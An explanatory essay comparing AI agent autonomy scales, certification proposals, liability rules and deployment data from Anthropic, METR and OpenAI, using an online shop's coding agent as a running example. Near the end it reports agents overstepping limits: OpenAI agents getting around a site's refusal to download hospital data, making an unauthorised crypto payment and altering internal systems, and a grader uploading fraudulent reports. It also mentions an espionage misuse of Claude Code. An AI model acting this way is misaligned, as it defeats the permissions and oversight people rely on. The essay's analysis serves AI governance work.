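In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang rank agents by the role left to the user. The user is an operator at the lowest level of autonomy, then a collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, an observer. They treat the level as a design choice, so a developer can change it without changing the model, tools or computer.

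Take an online shop that sometimes charges tax twice. A programmer there has a coding agent that can edit the shop's code, run tests, search the web and put a new version on the live site. The two could fix the fault in five ways:

1. As operator, the programmer finds the fault and decides what to change. The agent explains a function or suggests a line of code on request, and changes nothing without approval.
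2. As collaborator, the programmer edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and they split the work. The programmer rewrites the tax rule while the agent writes tests, and the programmer can take over at any time.
3. As consultant, the programmer gives advice, for example on how the shop rounds tax on discounted goods. The agent plans and does most of the work. The programmer can ask it for changes but doesn't take control of the work directly.
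4. As approver, the programmer hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step, such as putting the new version live.
5. As observer, the programmer can read the agent's log and press an emergency off switch. The agent fixes the fault and updates the live shop without accepting any other input.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. For example, a Level 3 agent asks the programmer how the shop rounds tax, while a Level 4 agent picks a rounding rule and asks the programmer to confirm it. Since both interrupt the user, counting how often an agent does so wouldn't reveal its level.

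Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and Level 4 for tasks with many small decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for tasks so complex that a person's input would make the result worse.

The levels combine who makes the plan, what the agent asks, and whether the user can take over, which don't always go together. If a coding agent plans everything itself but works on files the programmer can also edit, it has Level 3 planning and Level 2 control. An agent that never asks for anything but obeys when someone interrupts it doesn't quite fit Level 4 or Level 5.

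Still, users could benefit from knowing what role a product requires them to play. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it any instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do.

### What a certificate would promise

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to a stated set-up, including the model, its prompts, its tools and its environment. The shop's agent might have a certificate for "Level 4 at most, with this model, these instructions and these tools, on this shop's code". Other developers and other agents could read it in the agent's metadata.

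To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe. The outside body would run its own private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could do this.

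A certificate could help safety testers decide what to examine. They might focus on long-term planning in a Level 5 agent, and on whether a Level 3 agent consults its user at the right moments. Certificates could also help companies that combine agents from several developers, since a team of only Level 1 agents would do nothing until instructed and a team of only Level 5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

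Any change to the set-up can invalidate the certificate. If the shop gave its agent a tool for editing the customer database, the developer would have to apply again, although a minor update might get a faster review. Prompts are part of the set-up, so an agent that modified itself by rewriting its standing instructions could invalidate its certificate mid-task. It is less clear whether a new note in its memory would do the same. The certifier could approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does with change plans for medical devices.

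A certificate of this kind also relies on the user to prevent harm, which doesn't help when the user is malicious. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the attack by itself, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026). Requiring the agent to ask for approval before each consequential step would have slowed the attackers, but they could have approved every request.

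### Measuring how much help an agent needs

A certifier also needs a way to find out an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person, or a second AI agent playing that part, stands by to help. It works like this:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a pass threshold, T.
2. Run the agent with no help. If its success rate reaches T, the agent is at Level 5.
3. If it falls short, run it again with the help an approver would give, such as approving or rejecting actions. Record all the help.
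4. If it still falls short, add a consultant's advice, then a collaborator's share of the work, and so on until the agent reaches T.
5. Use the record from the round it passed to decide its level.

To save money, a tester can start at the level the agent seems to have, and then add or remove help.

The figures below are invented. They show two versions of a coding agent on 50 programming tasks, with T at 80 percent. The versions have different models but identical software, which in normal use makes both ask before deploying anything.

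| Help from the user | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 50 (54%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Approvals and rejections | 34 of 50 (68%) | Not needed |
| Advice and preferences as well | 41 of 50 (82%) | Not needed |
| Result | Level 3 | Level 5 |

The result depends heavily on the threshold T, which the proposal doesn't specify. The older model would be at Level 5 with a threshold of 50 percent and at Level 4 with a threshold of 65 percent. A developer who wanted a low label could therefore argue for a high threshold or pick harder tasks. Fifty tasks are also too few for a firm result, since a measured success rate of 82 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 69 to 90 percent.

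A more basic difficulty is that the test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which is close to a measure of capability, whereas the certificate is about how far the agent will go without a person. In the example, the two versions got different levels because the newer model is better at programming, even though both treat their users the same way. Capability benchmarks have the same weakness.

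The test can also understate an agent's autonomy, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose a third agent fails almost half its tasks when it works alone but never stops to ask for advice. The test would put it at Level 3 or below because it needs advice to pass. In the shop, it would act like a Level 5 agent and deploy its faulty code. A certificate for "Level 3 at most" would then falsely reassure people about the riskiest of the three agents.

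In the first round, an agent that waits for an approval nobody gives will fail, just like an agent that doesn't know how to do the task. The tester would have to read the logs to tell the two apart.

Feng and colleagues present this as a sketch. The certifier's private tests could check an agent's behaviour more directly. For example, a tester could set 300 tasks that each include a step requiring approval and count how often the agent goes ahead without it. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. Some tasks should make the agent more likely to skip asking for approval, for instance by making the user slow to answer or by including a web page that falsely claims the user has already agreed. If the surrounding software blocks the step until someone approves it, the tester can examine that block and rely less on the model's behaviour.

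### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, examine that surrounding software without running the agent. This is cheaper than a live test and gives the agent no chance to do damage. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making AI agents.

The scale has five attributes, each with three grades. Two concern the agent's possible impact: what actions it can take and what environment it works in. The other three concern oversight: how the software directs the agent's steps, when the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. A few settings show much of this information. One determines whether code runs inside a container, which keeps the agent from directly changing the computer it runs on. Another controls whether the agent asks for human input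 always, never, or only about when to stop.

Three researchers graded ten applications for autonomy. Eight got the highest grade for actions because they could run any code, and seven got the highest grade for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. None got the highest grade for observability, since all of them kept at least some logs.

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed fairly well about human involvement (0.65), which suggests that trained people with access to the code can judge autonomy better than Aiken's lay respondents could from a paragraph. They agreed much less about which actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools to those in the framework. This low agreement is a problem because an agent's possible actions probably matter more for harm than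 most of the other attributes.

The settings can also mislead, because an agent set to "always" ask may carry on after a delay if its developer has added an automatic reply. This moves it from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A system can also contain several agents. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent dealt with a person while the others worked alone, but Dream Team got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement and GraphRAG got the lowest.

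Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They acknowledge that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Inspecting the code also can't reveal whether the person reads the approval requests. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but think it misses too much of the interaction between agent and user.

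Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, though one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container. This may be the most useful finding for a regulator, because if most developers leave the settings alone, a rule requiring safe defaults in a popular framework could affect many agents at once.

### Levels that decide who pays

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) instead uses levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It borrows from British vehicle law the idea that responsibility should move from the user to the developer as the user loses control. An agent's level depends on how general its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach.

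At Levels 1 and 2 the user is mostly liable, and at Level 5 the developer bears much more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about where the shift begins. Its summary places the first shift in responsibility at Level 3, but a later passage keeps Level 3 users "in charge" and moves liability away from users only at Level 4. If the shop's agent were at Level 3 and overcharged a thousand customers, this difference could decide who had to repay them.

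Interface also considers strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay damages even after taking reasonable care. It suggests this might suit Level 5 agents and perhaps some Level 4 agents.

A simple rule of "less control, less liability" would create a moral hazard. A shop owner who expected the developer to pay for any damage might deploy a very autonomous agent without checking whether it worked well. Interface therefore wants users to keep some responsibility for choosing and overseeing their agents. This responsibility matters more for agents than for self-driving cars in Britain because agents, unlike those cars, don't need an authority's approval before people use them.

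Interface expects the levels to encourage developers to build better controls, such as requiring the user's approval for payments. But an approval step also lowers the agent's level, which leaves more of the liability with the user, much as Tesla's Level 2 label leaves responsibility with the driver. A developer could add an approval step mainly to avoid liability. If the agent sends the programmer 200 requests a day, the approvals may do more to protect its developer from liability than to protect the shop.

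### Autonomy as the result of a risk assessment

The framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* comes from ExxonMobil and gives each agent two grades. The capability grade, from C1 to C5, caps the autonomy the agent is allowed, from A1 to A5, so a C4 agent can get A4 at most. Reviewers then choose a lower level if they judge the risk unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

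At A2 an agent gives advice and people do everything else. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some other safeguard. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without approval for individual steps. At A5 people set only the policies.

ExxonMobil describes two systems that it runs one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4, but the company allows only A3 because a badly supervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a mistake could endanger people and a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

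In both cases, the company worked out the risk first and then decided how much autonomy to allow, whereas most other scales use autonomy to estimate risk. Starting with risk, as ExxonMobil did, makes more sense for a company that knows where its agent will work, but it would be much harder for a regulator who has to sort thousands of agents without that knowledge.

The evidence for ExxonMobil's framework is limited to two examples, and the company itself builds, grades and uses the systems. The framework leaves to future work the question of whether different reviewers would choose the same level. Its reversibility rating can also mislead. It counts a coding agent's changes to shared code as reversible because the software keeps every earlier version. But if a shop publishes each change automatically, customers may pay the wrong tax before anyone restores the old version.

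### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls how the program runs. At the lowest level, the model only produces text that the program displays. At the second level it chooses between two paths, at the third it picks a tool and how to use it, and at the fourth it decides whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

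Their case against the top level has four main steps:

1. The more the model controls, the less its developers and users do.
2. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions such as sending data to strangers.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do things its developers never foresaw, including overriding human control.
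4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

Mitchell and colleagues reached these conclusions by considering 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that higher autonomy increases the risks to several of them, partly because errors build up over many steps and because people trust a system too much if it is usually right. For other values, such as efficiency, both the benefits and the risks can grow with autonomy. Their evidence is mostly product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, which show what could go wrong but don't establish how often it does.

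They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. This is a strong argument for having a person check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one against agents that write code, since the warning computers nearly caused a disaster without writing any.

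Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could make up for human errors and help scientists understand human intelligence. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it.

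They define "fully autonomous" in two ways, and the scope of their argument depends on which definition is used. Their table of levels applies the term to any system whose model creates and runs new code. That would include ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, even when a person approves every command. Elsewhere they reserve it for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a container. The second definition is much easier to defend, and it would make the agent's environment at least as important as its ability to write code.

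### The same agent on every scale

Liu and colleagues have built a tool, ARC, that converts autonomy levels based on the five user roles into risk tiers. Levels 1 and 2 are low risk, Levels 3 and 4 are medium and Level 5 is high. ARC also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, including reversibility and how many people a failure could affect. A single score of 3 makes the agent high-risk, so low scores on other properties can't offset a severe danger. But long-term memory scores a 3, so even an assistant that stored only its user's birthday would be high-risk.

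The shop could set up its coding agent in three ways, using the same model each time. In the first, the agent asks the programmer before it puts a new version live. In the second, it updates the live shop without asking. In the third, it also works without asking, but only on an isolated copy of the shop with no internet connection, and a person later decides whether to use the result. Some of the labels below are judgment calls, especially Interface's.

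| Scale | Asks before going live | Goes live without asking | Works alone on an isolated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| Cihon and colleagues: human involvement | Middle autonomy | Highest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
| Cihon and colleagues: environment | Highest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Lowest autonomy |
| Interface | Level 3 or 4 | Level 4 or 5 | Unclear |
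| ExxonMobil: allowed autonomy | A3 | A4 | A3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Liu and colleagues | High risk | High risk | High risk |

The second set-up is clearly the most dangerous for the shop's customers, and the third is probably the safest. Only ExxonMobil's scale singles out the second, because its definition of A3 takes reversibility into account. The scale based on user roles gives the second and third the same label. ARC rates the first as high-risk because the shop is open to the public, and the third because every Level 5 agent is high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels doesn't distinguish between any of the three.

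Cihon and colleagues' grades distinguish the second set-up from the third, but on two separate lines. They don't combine the grades into a total, so a regulator would still have to decide how much an isolated environment makes up for the missing approval. This example shows that a law requiring extra safeguards for "highly autonomous agents" would have very different effects depending on the scale it used. One example can't show which scale is best overall, and a different agent might suit another scale better.

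### Singapore's framework and the lack of binding scales

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026, as official guidance for organisations that use agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework considers autonomy alongside other properties.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Under the framework, the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as which actions it can take, whether they are reversible, and how autonomous the agent is. The framework advises organisations to set limits at the planning stage, for example on the agent's access to tools and outside systems. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* reports that organisations should also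 define important checkpoints that require a person's approval.

With this approach, the shop could make its agent safer by removing its access to the live site or making old versions easy to restore, as well as by requiring approval. But the framework doesn't require the shop to do any of this. The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

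The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no autonomy scale for agents. A binding scale may exist elsewhere. In July 2026, however, Liu and colleagues described the guidance in several influential frameworks as largely voluntary and called the AI Act the closest thing to a binding rule, which suggests that binding scales are rare, if there are any.

Singapore may go further. In October 2026 its government said that existing guidelines already apply to the risks of agents, but it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). It was also considering stronger protection for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

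A week later IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. The kit checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026), all of which are easier to observe than a level of autonomy. IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). The scheme approves the testers, not the agents, but accredited firms could one day do the independent testing that autonomy certificates would need. On November 4, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was still working with industry and other countries to develop safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

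## Deployed agents: what happened when autonomy was measured

Scales of agent autonomy usually describe what a developer intends or what an agent can do in tests. An agent's code and its results in assisted evaluations do not show how much freedom customers give it after release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this using records of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models.

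### Two partial views of the same agents

Anthropic's first source was its coding agent, Claude Code. The company can follow a session from start to finish, so it can see how long the agent runs, when it asks a question and when the user steps in. But this is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

The second source was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can study only individual tool calls, such as a request to run a command or send a message. Anthropic sees the instructions and conversation that came before each call, but it can't reliably join separate requests into a session. If a customer's travel-booking agent searches 30 websites and then buys a ticket, Anthropic may not be able to tell that the searches and purchase belong to one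 trip. It also can't see whether someone at the customer's office checks the purchase afterwards.

Sampling by tool call also overrepresents agents that make many calls. A coding job with 400 file edits has 400 chances of entering the sample, compared with one for a bank transfer that takes a single call.

For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them and checked its labels against internal data where they could.

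### Most runs are short

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

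This increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. The company would have expected a jump at each release if better models were the only cause, so it suspects that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. New users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline, but Anthropic could not separate these causes.

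Run time is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, even if nobody supervises it more closely. Run time is an even poorer measure of harm, since a script that deletes old files every night might need only a few seconds.

A more direct measure comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Because Anthropic makes the agent, users elsewhere may have had less success than its staff.

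### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions.

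The people who approve less also interrupt more. In the first week, for example, the programmer at the online shop that charges tax twice reviews every command and refuses the bad ones before they run, so there is little to interrupt. Six months later, the programmer has turned on auto-approval, watches the log, and presses stop when the agent begins editing the wrong file. The programmer is still supervising, but now intervenes during the work instead of before it.

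Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight. That is plausible, but the figures are averages for groups of users, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Some may auto-approve everything and stop watching, while others approve by hand and interrupt often. Even among experienced users, about 91 percent of turns run without an interruption, and the data can't show how many of those turns anyone was watching.

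Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The most experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day.

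Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation. An agent that is free to continue may still stop and ask, so its exercised autonomy can be lower than its permitted autonomy. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

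On the API, some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People can't practically approve every step when there are hundreds. The drop is still a concern for any rule that relies on human approval, because a complex task offers more chances to make a mistake that nobody notices.

### A million tool calls scored for risk and autonomy

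To find out whether risky actions are also autonomous ones, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from the API. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was working independently. There were no fixed criteria for each number. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with unusually high risk or autonomy:

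| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

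A rule that put extra duties on agents with an autonomy score above 6 would cover the meeting reminders but not the sodium entry. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would cover the sodium entry, along with everything else in the table.

The table exaggerates how far autonomy and risk diverge, because it lists groups that are extreme on one or the other. Across all groups, Anthropic found that most actions were low in risk while autonomy varied widely. Few groups were high on both, and the company believes that many of the riskiest were security tests, not real attacks. The scores show that a regulator can't infer one property from the other, though the two may still be related.

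Some of the individual scores are debatable. A risk score of 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency seems low if the agent controls a family's savings but reasonable if the trades are simulated, and Anthropic couldn't tell which they were. A different weakness of the autonomy score is that it depends largely on how explicit the instructions were. A laboratory agent with exact instructions to move one container could score low even if nobody is in the room to stop it.

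About 80 percent of the calls in the same sample came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible. Having a human in the loop in some way doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved each action before it took effect. When the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation can include a person's message because the agent is moderating it, even though that person isn't directing the agent. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper limits on what the records show, though some customers may have safeguards outside the records.

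Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a change and often undo it. Agents that mostly email customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, since Anthropic counts those emails as irreversible. Even in this sample, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 actions.

Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because that would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, and the study didn't measure whether sessions with auto-approval caused more damage. But its data suggest a compromise it doesn't discuss, requiring approval only for irreversible actions. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would request approval about four times,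 which is few enough that a person could read each request properly.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, which people often cite as evidence of how long agents can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, so it is a measure of capability. According to the same page, it does not show how long an agent can act autonomously.

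METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the agent's horizon is *h* hours, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. Suppose *h* is 5 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent should then complete a 1-hour task 83 percent of the time and a 20-hour task 20 percent of the time. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability would be only 1 hour 15 minutes.

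Anthropic compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but says that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 42 minutes of an agent's time could be several hours of human work. Users also have good reason not to leave an agent alone with a task that it will fail half the time.

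METR's time-horizon estimates have risen quickly and become less precise. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and the best models were already completing most of the set. With so few hard tasks left, the estimates depend more on the choice of statistical method. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 percent. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

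METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new set of tasks includes longer ones than the old set. The models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

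The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent a larger or smaller gain, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set a threshold in hours would need to know how difficulty changes with task length around that threshold.

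### OpenAI's figures from its own research teams

Other companies have since published their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents, often several at once, for increasingly complex tasks. People still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures run time, not results. An agent that repeated the same failed experiment for eight hours would add a full workday to the total.

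In November, OpenAI published a second study under the same main title, which measured results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The same agents, at the same company and with much the same permissions, could therefore be left alone with one kind of work but not another.

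*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to dispute METR's charts. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated in METR's style are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which estimates the horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone. METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

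The studies of run time are hard to combine because they don't all define a turn the same way. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also uses records from Claude Code, but it counts everything between two human inputs as one turn, while Anthropic ends a turn when the agent stops. Anthropic's follow-up covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people up to April 2026, but it focuses mainly on whether people without coding experience can direct the agent.

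### What developers tell the public

Most outsiders lack access to usage records, so they depend on what developers publish. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the agents' behaviour, so the Index records what companies say about their products.

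They graded autonomy with the five user roles that Feng had helped devise, from operator (Level 1) to observer (Level 5):

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 while someone designs them, often 3 to 5 once deployed | 66% |

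A single product can cover much of the scale. ChatGPT Agent ranges from Level 2 to Level 4, so the same chat window can answer a question or carry out a series of actions on websites, and a user may not expect it to act. HubSpot's workflow agents are at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up, and at Level 5 once a database change can trigger them automatically. They can then run without approval, although they require it by default.

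The browser agents were usually the most autonomous. Users of two of the five could not easily intervene once a task had started. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but they found none for four agents that run autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones.

Developers disclosed much less about safety. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 had no public information. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and only three had documented third-party testing. Nine had published capability benchmark results.

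The more autonomous types also had more gaps, but autonomy may not be the reason. Many of the chat assistants come from large AI companies that publish long safety reports on everything they release, whereas business platforms tend to publish security certificates. When a field is empty, a customer or regulator who relies on public documents can't tell whether the company ran the test.

### When agents went beyond their permissions

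Claude Code exercises less autonomy than the user permitted when it stops to ask a question, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents exercised more than they were permitted. The company set up a public page for such incidents after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. It published the first six reports under its new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

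In one incident, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In another, a model under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Nobody had authorised either action. Both models' written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, but both went ahead. Claude Code often puts such questions to its user, but a model that can state the question can also answer it without consulting the user.

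Forlini reports that OpenAI marked two of the cases it added in October as critical. One was the hospital download. In the other, a model was looking up public data, which was acceptable in theory, but while doing so it accessed and changed internal systems.

OpenAI was slow to notice many of these cases. All four incidents it added in October had happened in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September. If nobody notices an incident for two months, the agent has in practice worked unsupervised during that time, whatever the company's policy requires.

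Training may also encourage agents to exceed their permissions. In the hospital case, another AI model graded the agent's answers but didn't consistently mark down the ones obtained by getting around the block. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. In the most recent incident, on October 6, an automated grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. These problems are a reason for caution about any figures that rest on one model's judgment of another, including Anthropic's scores, although researchers there checked some of the labels.

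OpenAI responded partly by cutting off its models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. A block that the model can't get around limits exercised autonomy more reliably than an instruction to ask first, which the model may not follow. The company also extended monitoring to all evaluation traffic, which should help it notice the next incident sooner.

As with the Tesla crash reports, nineteen incidents can't show how often agents exceed their permissions, because OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks its agents performed in the same period. The list also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of companies that disclose less.

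### What a label would have told a regulator

If a regulator had required an autonomy label before any of these agents went into use, Claude Code's would have been "Level 5 at most", since a user can turn on auto-approval and only watch. That label would have been accurate, but it would have covered both a user who approves each command and one who leaves the room. The regulator couldn't have learned from it that new users would use auto-approval in 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent.

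Anthropic couldn't have given agents on its API a reliable autonomy label, because its customers decide what tools the model gets and who checks its work. The customers know those things but can't see much of how the model was trained and tested. Either could therefore give the regulator an honest account that omits important information.

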